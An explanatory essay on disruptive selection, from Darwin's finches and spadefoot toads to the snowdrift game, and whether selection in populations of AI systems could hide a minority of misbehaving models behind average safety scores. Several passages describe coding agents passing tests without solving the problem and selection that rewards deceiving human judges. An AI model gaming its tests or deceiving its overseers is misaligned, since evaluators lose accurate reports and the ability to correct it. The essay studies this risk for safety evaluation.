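# Disruptive selection and hidden minority behaviour in populations of trained AI systems

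## Selection, populations of AI systems and average scores

Disruptive selection is natural selection in which individuals with extreme values of a trait leave more descendants than those with intermediate values. Biologists study it because it can split a population into two groups and sometimes, much later, into two species. The trait's average may hardly change, since one group ends up above the old average and the other below it.

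Several methods of building AI systems also work on populations. Developers train multiple models side by side and copy the best ones, or let coding agents write altered versions of themselves and choose among the results. If such a process can divide AI systems into a well-behaved group and a badly behaved one, a safety evaluation that gives only the average rate of misbehaviour could look reassuring even though a few systems misbehave most of the time.

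### Three modes of selection

A trait is any measurable property of a member of a population, such as a finch's beak depth or how often a coding agent cheats on its tasks. Fitness is the number of copies or descendants a member leaves. Field biologists can rarely count descendants, so they often measure a stand-in such as survival to the next season. In AI training, fitness usually means the score used to choose which members to copy.

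Selection also needs inheritance. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Without that resemblance, large-beaked birds could do well one year and large beaks would be no more common in the next generation. Critics have objected that Lewontin's principles leave out the population. The members of a species need not all belong to one population, and claims about selection are arbitrary unless they specify which individuals compete with each other. The same objection applies to AI systems.

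Biologists distinguish three modes of selection by the shape of the curve relating fitness to a trait. Under directional selection, fitness rises towards one end of the trait's range. A drought on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major in 1976–1977 favoured plants with large, tough-shelled seeds, which only medium ground finches with unusually powerful beaks could eat. Beak depth in the population increased within two years. *Fluctuating selection* recounts that heavy rain in 1983 brought back small, soft seeds and reversed the trend.

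Under stabilizing selection, individuals with intermediate trait values have the highest fitness. Human birth weight is the usual example. *High birth weight and perinatal mortality among siblings*, a study of Norwegian births from 1967 to 2011, found that deaths around the time of birth were more common among very small babies and the very heaviest. *Optimal birth weight and term mortality risk differ among different ethnic groups* reports a U-shaped mortality curve in all five American groups it compared, although the safest weight was somewhat above the average in each.

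Disruptive selection reverses that curve, with low fitness in the middle and higher fitness on both sides. The medium ground finch is again an example. One population on Santa Cruz Island contains a small-beaked and a large-beaked group. When researchers first netted birds there in 2004, they also found "plenty of individuals with intermediate-size beaks", according to *New Research on Darwin's Finches Offers Rare Glimpse Into How Species Diverge* (2008). Over the next two years, the intermediate birds declined sharply. Beausoleil, Frishkoff and colleagues (2019), in *Temporally varying disruptive selection in the medium ground finch (Geospiza fortis)*, extended the record to nine years and more than 600 birds, counting a bird as a survivor if anyone caught it again in a later year. Their survival curves had at least two peaks in all six intervals they analysed, but the dip between the peaks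 was statistically significant in only three.

A simple equation captures all three shapes. Let z be the trait and w the fitness, and fit the curve

w = a + bz + cz².

The term b measures the directional part. Selection is stabilizing if c is negative and the curve peaks within the range of living individuals. It is disruptive if c is positive and the curve has its lowest point within that range. The directional and curved parts can occur together, so a population can divide and shift its average at the same time. *Widespread disruptive selection in the wild is associated with intense resource competition* (Martin and Pfennig, 2012) surveyed Mexican spadefoot toad tadpoles, which range from round-bodied omnivores to large-jawed carnivores. It found disruptive selection in 11 of 15 ponds and directional selection towards the carnivores in 12.

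"Disruptive" describes the fitness curve, whereas "bimodal" describes a population whose distribution of trait values has two separate peaks. Selection against intermediates can continue for years in a population that still has many of them, as the tadpoles show, and two peaks can arise from causes other than selection.

### What counts as a population of AI systems

A population of AI systems is a set of separately trained or modified systems compared on the same trait. Each system is a member, so a thousand conversations with one chatbot are a thousand samples from a single member. Four kinds of population appear in the research literature, and they differ in what passes from one member to another and what selects among them.

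The most direct analogue of breeding is a group of models that learn in parallel. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017), from the AI company DeepMind, introduced the standard method, population-based training (PBT). Each model trains on its own for a while, and PBT then evaluates it. If a model is doing badly, PBT replaces its weights, the numbers a network has learned, with a copy of a stronger model's weights. PBT also copies the stronger model's hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate, and alters them at random before training resumes. Because PBT copies all the weights, the new copy starts with everything the stronger model has learned. PBT selects models by their average reward per episode or their performance on a validation set, meaning problems held back from training. At the end it returns only the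 highest-scoring model.

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) recently applied PBT to large language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, training eight learners in parallel on puzzles, mathematics and office-style tasks. A replaced model receives the donor's weights and optimizer state (the training algorithm's running statistics), plus a random mix of the two models' hyperparameters. Because validation scores are noisy, a model is replaced only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails the best one by more than a set margin.

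In an evolutionary search, the population is usually an archive of past and present members from which the search draws parents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with one coding agent, a program built around a language model, and had agents rewrite their own code for 80 rounds. Each child inherits its parent's code with modifications. The language model stays frozen, so members of the archive differ in their tools and working methods but not in the model's weights. The archive permanently keeps every agent that can still edit code.

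Selection in this search therefore works through the odds of becoming a parent. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) gives the rule: the search draws an agent with probability proportional to

σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c),

where s is the agent's benchmark score, c is the number of children it already has, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A childless agent that solves half the tasks gets a weight of 0.5, and a childless agent that solves a fifth of them gets about 0.05. Once the better agent has nine children, its weight has fallen to 0.05 as well. Score and novelty both count, in other words, and a high scorer does not take over the whole search. The archive remains in current use: *Hyperagents* (2026) keeps it while letting agents also modify the procedure by which they improve themselves.

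Members can also train against one another. *PopuLoRA* (Castanyer, Bradway et al., 2026) uses four "teachers" that write programming problems and four "students" that try to solve them. All eight share one frozen language model, and each has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights. A teacher's reward rises with its student's failure rate but is zero if the student never succeeds. Every ten steps, a child of top-ranked parents replaces the lowest-ranked member of each group. The child inherits either a randomly altered copy of one parent's adapter weights or a combination of two parents' weights. The ranking is based on match results, so a member's fitness depends on who else is in the population, which would not be the case with a fixed benchmark.

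PopuLoRA also shows why it matters which systems are counted as one population. An evaluator who pooled the teachers with the students might well find two clusters that reflect only the two jobs the designers assigned.

Finally, repeated training runs that differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the initial weights and the order of the data, form a population that does not evolve. No run inherits from another, and none is selected by its score during training. (A developer who trains ten models and releases the best does select, but only once, and there is no next generation.) Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, still found that performance can be bimodal across seeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) follows this up with ten initialisations at each of five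 model sizes. Seed runs are the natural comparison for any split attributed to selection, because selection cannot be the cause of a split between them.

### Traits that the score measures and traits that it misses

The score in these methods nearly always measures capability: puzzles solved, programs that pass their tests. A safety evaluator cares about other traits, such as how often a model deceives its user. Selection can still change a trait of this kind. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses a standard result from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, which gives the change in the average of any trait z from one generation to the next:

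change in average z = Cov(f / f̄, z) + transmission term.

Here f is a member's fitness, f̄ is the average fitness, and the covariance measures how strongly high values of z go together with high fitness. The transmission term covers differences between parents and their offspring. Suppose half the agents in a population write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. These agents have a fitness of 1.2, the honest ones have a fitness of 0.8, and offspring behave exactly like their parents. The covariance is then 0.1, and the cheating share rises from 50% to 60% in one generation, even though nobody intended to reward cheating.

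Harris applies the same reasoning to deception. In his model, humans decide how much computing power each AI's descendants receive. If deceiving the human judges adds to an AI's fitness on top of its real ability, selection favours both ability and deception. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgment, but that helps only to the extent that the tasks prevent cheating. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that repeated self-modification in their own system could amplify misalignment where benchmarks omit safety. They monitored the agents' behaviour and code changes and found no evidence of harmful behaviour.

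The Price equation describes an average, so it cannot by itself show whether a population divides. Selection can split a population in misbehaviour only if one of the extremes that the score favours is associated with good conduct and the other with bad. For example, a search might reward very quick coding agents and very thorough ones over those in between. This would split the population by working style, which would concern a safety evaluator only if one style came with more misbehaviour than the other.

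### Averages over members, test cases and samples

A mean-based metric reports an evaluation result as a single average. One experiment can involve several averages, each taken over something different. Castanyer and colleagues' headline result is the mean score over all members of the population, for example 27.0 on a set of recent competition programming problems, against 17.3 for a single model trained without a population. Each member's score is itself an average over test cases, since it is the percentage of problems that member solved. Training also uses an average over repeated samples, because each student attempts the same problem eight times and the share of successful attempts sets the teacher's reward.

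An average over repeated samples can hide a response that a model gives only occasionally to the same prompt. An average over test cases can hide a model's bad behaviour on one narrow kind of request. An average over the members of a population can hide a few models that misbehave often among many that do not, and the term minority behaviour refers here to this last pattern. For instance, a misbehaviour rate of 5% across twenty models is equally consistent with one model that always misbehaves and nineteen that never do, or with twenty that each misbehave one time in twenty.

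Some researchers report more than the mean. Castanyer and colleagues also report each member's scores separately, and note that even the weakest member beat the single model overall. Xu and colleagues plot individual evaluation results around their average curves. Both sets of figures measure capability, however, and members with similar capability may still behave differently.

### The worry as a chain of four links

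The concern about hidden minorities is a conditional argument, and it can fail at any of four points.

1. Selection favours the extremes. The training method has to give members at both ends of a trait higher fitness than members in the middle, and the trait has to be misbehaviour or something that accompanies it.
2. The population divides and stays divided. Neither group may drive out the other, and new intermediate members must not keep filling the gap, which requires conditions beyond a dip in the fitness curve.
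3. The average stays intermediate. If the badly behaved group grows, or its behaviour worsens with no change elsewhere, the average rises and an evaluator can see that something has happened.
4. The evaluation reports only that average. A table of results for each member, or even the single worst result, could expose the minority.

The last two links do not depend on why the population divided. Two clusters would pose the same problem for an evaluator whether they came from selection or from random seeds alone. The next sections test each link in turn, starting with the biological conditions under which selection against intermediates produces a lasting split.

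## When selection against intermediates splits a population

Selection against intermediates widens the spread of a trait, but a population can spread out a lot without forming two groups. Two groups appear only if the selection is strong or continues for many rounds, and usually both last only if each does better when it is rare. Inheritance can also work against a split, because parents from opposite groups can have intermediate offspring.

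### One round of selection

Biologists describe a fitness curve with two numbers called selection gradients. Take a trait with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a mean of zero and a variance of P, and divide each individual's fitness by the population average, so that relative fitness averages 1. The directional gradient, β, is the average slope of the curve, counting each slope in proportion to the number of individuals at that trait value. The quadratic gradient, γ, is the average curvature, weighted in the same way. Phillips and Arnold (1989), in *Visualizing Multivariate Selection*, explain how the two gradients change a population. For a single measured trait, the equations reduce to

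change in mean = Pβ

change in variance = P²(γ − β²).

Both equations compare the individuals present before selection with those that remain after it. How much of the change reaches the next generation depends on inheritance. The first equation is another form of the Price equation's covariance term, since β equals the covariance between fitness and the trait, divided by P.

The second equation includes β² because directional selection narrows a distribution by removing individuals from one side. With P = 1, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, the mean rises by 0.4 while the variance falls by 6%, even though the fitness curve bends upwards. A positive γ by itself is therefore weak evidence of disruptive selection, which also requires the curve's lowest point to lie within the population's range of trait values.

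In the fitted curve w = a + bz + cz², with z measured from the mean, β is b and γ is 2c. *Estimating the relationship between fitness and metabolic rate* notes that researchers have to double c themselves. The curve's low point is at −β/γ. In the spadefoot toad pond where Martin and Pfennig found the strongest disruptive selection, β was 0.031 and γ was 0.126, so the low point was a quarter of a standard deviation from the mean, on the omnivore side. In another pond, β was 0.017 and γ was 0.016, which would put the low point a full standard deviation from the mean. A formal test could not confirm that this point lay within the range of the tadpoles caught, but Martin and Pfennig still counted selection in the pond as disruptive after inspecting a smoothed curve.

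The case that matters most for an evaluator who sees only averages is β = 0 with γ positive. The mean then stays exactly where it was and the variance grows by P²γ. To see what happens to the shape of the distribution, set P to 1 and let fitness be

w(z) = 1 + (γ/2)(z² − 1).

Subtracting 1 from z² keeps average fitness at 1. Multiplying the original bell curve by w gives the distribution after selection, which has a variance of 1 + γ. The distribution's slope is zero at z = 0 and wherever z² = 3 − 2/γ, which has nonzero solutions only if γ is greater than 2/3. Below this threshold, the population still has a single peak in the same place, but it is lower and broader. At γ = 0.5, for example, the variance has grown by half but there is still only one group. At γ = 1 there are two peaks, each one original standard deviation from the old mean, but the distribution is only about 18% lower in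 the middle than at the peaks.

Reaching the threshold of γ = 2/3 takes strong selection, because an individual two standard deviations from the mean must be three times as fit as one at the mean. In the toad ponds, the statistically significant positive values of γ ranged from 0.011 to 0.126. The comparison is rough, because Martin and Pfennig used the logarithm of body size as a proxy for fitness, and differences in survival could be larger. Still, it helps explain how a population under disruptive selection can keep many intermediates.

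The effects of weak selection can build up over repeated rounds. If offspring are exact copies of their parents and the fitness curve never changes, two peaks appear once the number of rounds exceeds 1/γ − 1/2. With γ at 0.126 in the first round, that takes eight rounds. But the calculation also assumes that the two sides of the curve are perfectly balanced, and a small imbalance builds up just as steadily.

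### Fixed fitness peaks push a population to one side

In each round, a group's share of the population is multiplied by its fitness divided by the average fitness, which is how *Natural selection. VI. Partitioning the information in fitness and characters* (2013) defines fitness. If two groups start at equal size and one has a 5% fitness advantage, after 50 rounds the fitter group is about 11.5 times as large as the other (1.05^50), a split of about 92:8. After 100 rounds, the less fit group makes up less than 1% of the population.

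The average shifts toward one group during this process. If the two groups have trait values of −1 and +1, the average moves from 0 to 0.84 in the first 50 rounds, so an evaluator who tracked only the average would notice the change.

Rueffler, Van Dooren and colleagues (2006), in *Disruptive selection and then what?*, use a similar situation to separate two types of disruptive selection that earlier biologists had often conflated. They describe an animal that eats large and small seeds, where factors other than its feeding keep the supply of both roughly constant. Animals of intermediate size are poor at eating either kind. The fitness curve has two fixed peaks with a valley between them, and a population that starts slightly to one side of the valley floor evolves towards the nearer peak. A population can start near the valley floor after reaching a new habitat or after a sudden change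 in its old one, but it cannot evolve to that point. It also does not stay there for long, so disruptive selection has little time to increase variation.

A fixed benchmark resembles the constant seed supply, since a model's score on it does not depend on the other models in the population.

### A minimum that attracts the population

The outcome changes if individuals use up the resource they compete for. In Rueffler and colleagues' second example, seeds range continuously from very small to very large, and medium seeds are the most common. Selection at first favours animals that eat medium seeds. Once most of the population does so, medium seeds become scarce, and animals that prefer slightly smaller or larger ones have more to eat. The population has therefore evolved to a point where its typical member has the lowest fitness.

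This is negative frequency dependence, meaning that a type's fitness falls as it becomes more common. It also explains why the population stays at the fitness minimum, because the fitness curve moves when the population does. If the population's average drifts to the right, the low point of the curve shifts even further to the right. The population is then on the left-hand slope, and selection pushes it back. Selection against intermediates can therefore last long enough for variation to build up on both sides.

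Rare types can also gain such an advantage without competition for food. Common types may attract more predators, suffer more disease or have too few partners of another species they depend on. Rare types also do better in the snowdrift game, a model of cooperation in which free riders gain most when they are few.

Suppose that, as in the earlier arithmetic, group A has a 5% advantage over group B when the two are equally common, but that the advantage now shrinks by half a percentage point for every percentage point that A gains. The advantage disappears when A reaches 60% of the population. If A reaches 70% by chance, it has a 5% disadvantage and declines. The population therefore settles at 60:40 instead of heading for 100:0, and its average trait value settles at 0.2 if A has a value of +1 and B a value of −1. Both groups persist, although B is less fit when the two are equally common.

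### Conditions for evolutionary branching

In evolutionary branching, a population evolves to a fitness minimum and divides there into two coexisting types. Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Speciation*, state the conditions for it in terms of the fitness of a rare mutant. Let x be the trait value of the established population, called the residents, and y that of the mutant. The mutant's invasion fitness, f(y, x), is its long-run exponential growth rate while it is still too rare to affect its surroundings. The mutant can spread if f is positive and dies out if f is negative. A mutant identical to the residents does neither, so f(x, x) = 0.

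A trait value x* is a branching point if four conditions hold when y and x both equal x*:

1. ∂f/∂y = 0. Selection does not favour a shift in either direction.
2. ∂²f/∂x∂y + ∂²f/∂y² < 0. Populations on either side of x* evolve towards it.
3. ∂²f/∂x² + ∂²f/∂y² > 0. Two similar types near x* can each spread when rare, and so can coexist.
4. ∂²f/∂y² > 0. The residents are at a fitness minimum, and mutants on both sides can invade.

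For a single trait in a population that starts with one type, the second and fourth conditions together guarantee the third. They also show why fixed fitness peaks cannot cause branching. If fitness depends only on an individual's own trait, the mutant's advantage is g(y) − g(x) for some fixed curve g, and the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y is zero. The second condition then requires g to curve downwards at x*, while the fourth requires it to curve upwards. Both can hold only if the mixed derivative is negative, so a mutant's fitness must depend on the residents' trait.

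A model of competition for food makes this concrete. Geritz and colleagues use

f(y, x) = r[1 − a(y, x)K(x)/K(y)],

where r is the basic growth rate and K(x) = 1 − x² is the number of individuals of type x that the environment can support, in relative terms. The function a(y, x) = exp(−(y − x)²/2σ²) gives the strength of competition between two types, which weakens as they become less alike. A small σ means that types escape each other's competition after diverging only a little.

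The environment can support the most individuals at x = 0, so a population of one type evolves to that point. It could support 99% as many individuals of a rare mutant type at y = 0.1. If σ is 0.5, the mutant faces 98% of the competition that residents face from each other, so it grows at about 0.01r. If σ is 1, it faces 99.5% of the competition, so its growth rate is about −0.005r and it dies out. The growth rate changes sign at σ ≈ 0.71. The population therefore branches only if individuals that diverge from the majority escape competition faster than they lose food. In a simulation with σ = 0.35, the population branched and then branched again.

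Once two types coexist on either side of the branching point, only mutants outside the interval between them can invade, because any mutant inside it has negative fitness. A successful mutant eliminates the resident now in the middle, because the fitness curve near the branching point is a parabola and can support no more than two types at once. Repeated replacements widen the gap between the two types. The process ends when each type reaches its own peak, where selection is no longer disruptive.

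The amount of migration between environments can determine whether a population splits. Geritz and colleagues describe a model in which migration links two habitats that favour different trait values. With high migration, a generalist halfway between the two optima is stable and the population does not divide. With somewhat less, the generalist becomes a branching point and the population evolves into two habitat specialists. With less still, the population evolves away from the generalist point, but there are two new branching points, one on each side. At very low migration, a population that starts with one type specialises in one habitat and stays there. Two specialists could also coexist stably at this level of migration, but small evolutionary steps from a single type do not lead to that state.

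The mathematics assumes a large, well-mixed population in which mutations are rare and have small effects. Populations of AI systems often have only a handful of members, and one edit to an agent's code can change its behaviour greatly, so the conditions for a split can guide thinking about AI training but do not forecast its results. The general approach remains in use. *Directional and disruptive selection in populations structured by class and continuous ontogeny*, for example, applies the same first and second derivatives to organisms that only partly adjust their traits to their circumstances.

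### Copying and interbreeding

In the branching model, inheritance is clonal, meaning that offspring are copies of one parent apart from occasional mutations. A large-beaked parent therefore has large-beaked offspring no matter how many small-beaked birds live nearby. Selection removes intermediates, and only new mutations produce more. Rueffler and colleagues conclude that two clonal types on opposite sides of an attracting minimum can coexist, because each has an advantage when it is rare.

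Interbreeding works against the split by replacing the intermediates that selection removes in each generation. Suppose that half the birds have a beak size of 0.5 and half have a beak size of 1.5, that many genes with small effects determine beak size, and that birds choose mates at random. Half of all matings are then between the groups, and their offspring have an average beak size of 1, where fitness is lowest.

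Sexual populations can escape this in several ways. Birds may come to prefer mates like themselves (assortative mating). One version of a gene may become dominant, so that an individual with two different versions looks like one extreme instead of a blend. Or the genes that affect the trait may become so tightly linked that offspring inherit them as a block. Each of these changes has to evolve, and if none does, the population may never split.

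Most AI methods that use selection, including population-based training and the Darwin Gödel Machine, are closer to the clonal case, so they largely avoid interbreeding, which biologists regard as one of the most serious obstacles to a split. The nearest counterpart to interbreeding is model merging, which combines the weights of two models. However, a split also requires rare types to have an advantage, and clonal copying does not provide one. Without that advantage, copying the fitter group faithfully only helps it to take over.

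### Responses other than a split

A population held at a fitness minimum is under pressure to become more varied, and splitting in two is only one way to do that. Rueffler and colleagues list about a dozen responses, and they think the formation of two species in one place is unlikely to be the most common.

One alternative to a genetic split is phenotypic plasticity, the ability of a single genotype to produce different traits in different conditions. Some aquatic buttercups grow one kind of leaf under water and another kind above it. Each plant can grow both, so the population isn't split into two groups. Theory suggests that plasticity is more likely than a genetic split where reliable cues exist, where responding to them reduces fitness only slightly, and where individuals or their genes often move between environments. Similarly, if every model in a population of AI systems behaves well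 in one setting and badly in another, the population has no minority of misbehaving models.

The sexes can also diverge. In the purple-throated carib, a Caribbean hummingbird, males and females have bills of different sizes, and each sex feeds fastest at the flowers that fit its bill. Learning can have a similar effect without genetic change. Individual finches on Cocos Island specialise in different foods regardless of age, sex or body shape, possibly because they copy other birds. When conditions are unpredictable, selection may favour parents that produce a mixture of offspring, which is called bet-hedging.

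An immigrant species with a more extreme trait can also fill one of the two roles, after which the residents evolve towards the other. In models where predators adapt to their prey, a prey species with enough genetic variation can escape the fitness minimum, and the two species then evolve in response to each other, either in cycles or towards ever more extreme traits.

The population may also become broader. A continuous range of types can use the whole range of resources, and disruptive selection then fades without leaving a gap in the middle. Threespine sticklebacks, small fish that live in coastal lakes in British Columbia, are an example. Most of the lakes contain one stickleback species of intermediate form. Some of these populations experience disruptive selection, and their members have responded by specialising, so fish that look a little more like plankton feeders eat more plankton.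 A few lakes contain two species, one that feeds on plankton and one that feeds on the lake bottom, but the evidence better supports the explanation that marine fish colonised these lakes twice than that one population split.

The first response to disruptive selection may depend on what variation is available when the selection begins. Rueffler and colleagues propose that the fastest response may relieve the pressure before slower ones develop. A species that learns easily, for example, may relieve it through learned differences in behaviour and never divide genetically.

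### Experiments and surveys of wild animals

The most direct test of selection against intermediates comes from *Timema*, wingless stick insects that rely on camouflage to escape birds and lizards. Green insects are hard to see on leaves, and dark ones on stems. In *Disruptive selection and the evolution of discrete color morphs*, Villoutreix, de Carvalho and colleagues (2023) tested whether insects of intermediate colour survive less well on plants whose leaves and stems differ sharply in colour. They collected 602 insects of one species, of which 40 (6.6%) were intermediate. They released all 40 with 40 green and 40 dark insects, which raised the share of intermediates to a third in the experimental population.

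The researchers put half the insects on chamise and California lilac, which have distinctly green leaves and brown stems, and the other half on mountain mahogany, whose leaf and stem colours grade into each other. Each treatment received 20 green, 20 intermediate and 20 dark insects, divided between two sites. Two days later the researchers searched the plants and recaptured 8 green, 2 intermediate and 6 dark insects on chamise and lilac, and 8 green, 13 intermediate and 5 dark on mountain mahogany.

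The numbers of green and dark survivors hardly differed between the treatments, so nearly all of the effect was on the intermediates. Villoutreix and colleagues estimated that on chamise and lilac, green insects were about 3.7 times as fit as intermediates and dark insects about 2.8 times as fit. On mountain mahogany, intermediates did best. The experiment was small and brief, with one plant of each host species at each site, and recapture is an imperfect measure of survival. But a randomisation test gave a probability of 0.004 for a difference this large between treatments. Because the researchers chose where each insect went, they could attribute the difference to the plants.

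A comparison of three *Timema* species fits the experiment. The statistical distance in colour between the green and dark insects was 14.0, 17.4 and 29.2 for the three species. The corresponding distances between the leaves and stems of their host plants were 10.1, 21.8 and 39.3, in the same order. Three species are too few to establish a general relationship, but the pattern is consistent with a gap in the environment producing a gap in the population.

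Interbreeding produces few intermediates in the two *Timema* species with the most distinct colours. In these species, a single stretch of the genome that rarely recombines controls body colour, and green is dominant. Green and dark insects mate readily, but their offspring are usually either green or dark. The third species has several separate colour genes that do recombine, and its colours are more continuous. It is less clear why both colours persist. Earlier work on *Timema* found that rarity affects selection on the insects' white stripe, but did not find the same for body colour. The experiment therefore demonstrates selection against intermediates, but does not show that rare colours have an advantage.

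The spadefoot toads provide better evidence for that second ingredient. Martin and Pfennig made 22 collections from their 15 ponds over four summers, with a median of 130 tadpoles per collection. They combined jaw muscle size, mouthpart shape and the number of tooth rows into one index running from omnivore to carnivore, and related it to body size. They also graded each pond's tadpole density and food supply as low, medium or high. Disruptive selection was stronger where tadpoles were crowded (P = 0.004) and where there was less food per tadpole (P = 0.005). Stabilizing selection appeared in only three collections, all from ponds with weak competition.

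The theory of attracting minima predicts this association, although a survey cannot rule out some other difference between crowded and uncrowded ponds. Earlier experiments on the same species also support the theory, showing that selection comes to favour omnivores as carnivores become common and compete for a limited supply of shrimp. That would explain why carnivores have not taken over despite being favoured in most ponds.

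Martin and Pfennig found it harder to explain why intermediates persist. They suggest that females choose males in good condition, whatever form the males took as tadpoles, so opposite types interbreed and produce intermediates. Plasticity may also contribute. A tadpole starts to develop into a carnivore when it eats shrimp, but if it later loses the competition for shrimp, its carnivore features shrink and it ends up in between. Selection also varies between ponds and years, and intermediates sometimes do best.

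### Inferring selection from two clusters

Some researchers start with a population that already has two forms and try to infer how they arose. *Rapid sympatric ecological differentiation of crater lake cichlid fishes within historic times* (Elmer, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2010) describes fish in Lake Apoyeque, a volcanic crater lake in Nicaragua. About 19% of the fish sampled had thick lips and the rest had thin ones. Genetic evidence suggested that a single group had colonised the lake only about 100 years earlier, so the two forms probably did not come from separate arrivals, unlike those of the sticklebacks.

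For each of six traits, the researchers compared how well one normal distribution and a mixture of two fitted the data. They used a score called AICc, which improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra parameters. They treated the two descriptions as equally plausible if their scores differed by up to 5 points, and took a difference of 5 to 8 points as moderate support for the better one and more than 8 as strong support.

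| Trait | Advantage of two distributions over one | Support for two |
|---|---|---|
| Body shape | 551.57 | Strong |
| Throat jaw shape | 457.15 | Strong |
| Lip size | 308.64 | Strong |
| Stomach contents | 19.48 | Strong |
| Nitrogen isotopes in muscle | 7.16 | Moderate |
| Carbon isotopes in muscle | 4.89 | Neither preferred |

The isotope measurements reflect a fish's diet. Nitrogen indicates how high in the food chain the fish feeds, and carbon gives a clue to where in the lake its prey lives. A single normal distribution fitted the carbon data poorly, but the result was still equivocal, because a distribution can depart from one bell curve without clearly being two. Two overlapping bell curves can also add up to a single peak, so a test for separate peaks can miss them. For the diet and isotope measurements, the researchers examined nearly equal numbers of thick-lipped and thin-lipped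 fish (29 and 31 for isotopes, for example), which makes a second cluster easier to detect than in a random catch, where only one fish in five would be thick-lipped.

Elmer and colleagues interpret the two forms as a likely early stage of speciation under disruptive selection. They did not measure survival or reproduction, so they inferred the selection from the shape of the distributions. They found no difference between the two forms in 11 variable stretches of nuclear DNA, and only a weak one (P = 0.064) in mitochondrial DNA, which fish inherit from their mothers. They think the forms are unlikely to be variants within one interbreeding population or the result of plasticity, but they could not exclude either possibility. Their data are convincing evidence that the fish differ in several traits at once, but much weaker evidence about why they differ.

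### The same selection with different outcomes

Researchers can rarely restart a wild population from the same point to see whether a result repeats, but they can restart a simulation. In *Ecological disruptive selection acting on quantitative loci can drive sympatric speciation*, Venkataraman and Saini (2024) simulated a population of interbreeding birds. Every bird began with a beak size of 1, midway between the sizes suited to two kinds of food, 0.5 and 1.5. Many genes controlled beak size, and a bird's fitness fell as more birds used the same food. Each run lasted 50 generations, and they repeated it 50 times.

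Each population either divided into small-beaked and large-beaked groups, moved entirely to one kind of food, or failed to divide and still contained birds with the original beak size at the end. Venkataraman and Saini report that the same strength of selection can produce any of these outcomes, and that changing the strength changes how often each one happens. They defined strength as the distance between the two fitness peaks divided by the sum of their widths. At the lowest value they tested, 1.67, no population split. Splits became more frequent as selection grew stronger, up to a point, after which more and more populations moved to one kind of food instead.

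Chance in the first few generations causes that reversal. When selection is very strong, only the rare birds that already have a beak close to 0.5 or 1.5 leave many offspring. If most of these birds happen to be near the same value, their descendants can take over before the other group is established. The penalty for crowding, which gives the rarer group an advantage, did not always prevent this. Takeovers were less common when some genes had larger effects than others or when one version of each gene was dominant, because well-adapted birds then appeared sooner near both values.

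Venkataraman and Saini conclude that a split does not require extremely strong disruptive selection, but their fitness formula gives reason for caution. At a strength of 1.67, where no population split, a bird with the original beak size has only about a quarter of the fitness of the best-adapted birds, before any effect of crowding. At 2.94, the next strength they report, splits did occur, and such a bird has little more than 1% of the fitness of the best-adapted birds. Selection that seems moderate on their scale is severe compared with selection in the toad ponds. Clonal populations should need weaker selection to split, since they do not have to overcome interbreeding, but they are no better protected against an unlucky start. In a population of eight models, losing one or two members could remove an entire group.

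## A population that splits while its average barely moves

*The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors* (Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback, 2004) uses the continuous snowdrift game to study how a uniform population could split into individuals that invest heavily in a common good and others that invest very little. The game is a simple enough model of evolutionary branching that the population's average investment can be followed through the whole split.

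### The game

In the snowdrift game, snow has blocked the porch of an apartment building, and nobody can leave until someone shovels. Everyone benefits from a clear porch, but only those who shovel do the work. In the classic version, two residents each choose to shovel or stay inside. It is best to shovel if the other resident won't and to stay inside if the other will, so shovellers and free riders can coexist. EvoLudo, a website that simulates such games, gives yeast as a biological example. Yeast cells secrete an enzyme that turns the sugar around them into food, which neighbouring cells can also take. A cell that makes little enzyme reproduces faster, but if no cell makes any, they all starve.

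In the continuous version, each player invests some amount between 0 and 1. A player who invests x alongside a partner who invests y earns

B(x + y) − C(x), where B(s) = b₂s² + b₁s and C(x) = c₂x² + c₁x.

Both players receive the benefit B of their total investment, but each pays only for their own share. Hauert, in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, simulates the game with b₂ = −1.4, b₁ = 6, c₂ = −1.6 and c₁ = 4.56. With these values, the first unit of total investment is worth 4.6 to each player and the second only 1.8, so players have a reason to invest less when others invest more. Costs also level off. Investing 0.5 costs 1.88, and going from 0.5 to 1 adds only 1.08, which gives players a reason to invest either a lot or nothing.

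### From one group to two

Suppose that everyone invests x and that a rare mutant invests y. If payoff stands for fitness, the mutant's advantage over the residents is

f(y, x) = B(x + y) − C(y) − [B(2x) − C(x)].

The slope of f at y = x shows which way selection pushes the population:

B′(2x) − C′(x) = (4b₂ − 2c₂)x + b₁ − c₁ = 1.44 − 2.4x.

This is positive when x is below 0.60 and negative when it is above, so the population evolves to an investment of 0.60 from either side. In general, the resting point is x* = (b₁ − c₁)/(2c₂ − 4b₂).

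At that point the mutant's advantage becomes

f(y, 0.6) = (b₂ − c₂)(y − 0.6)² = 0.2(y − 0.6)².

The square is positive on both sides of 0.60, so the population has evolved to a fitness minimum, where any mutant that invests more or less than the residents does better than they do. A mutant that invests nothing earns 3.096 and one that invests everything earns 3.056, while the residents earn 3.024.

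When x* lies between 0 and 1, branching in this game requires 2b₂ < c₂ < b₂ < 0. The condition 2b₂ < c₂ makes the population evolve towards x*, and c₂ < b₂ makes x* a fitness minimum. Here 2b₂ = −2.8, c₂ = −1.6 and b₂ = −1.4, so both conditions hold. If each extra unit of investment cost more than the last (c₂ > 0), the population would never branch.

Two groups now move apart until one invests 1 and the other invests 0. Let p be the share of full investors. A full investor pays a cost of 2.96 and receives a benefit of 6.4 with another full investor or 4.6 with a non-investor. A non-investor pays nothing and receives 4.6 with a full investor and nothing with another non-investor. Their average payoffs are therefore

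full investor: 6.4p + 4.6(1 − p) − 2.96 = 1.64 + 1.8p

non-investor: 4.6p.

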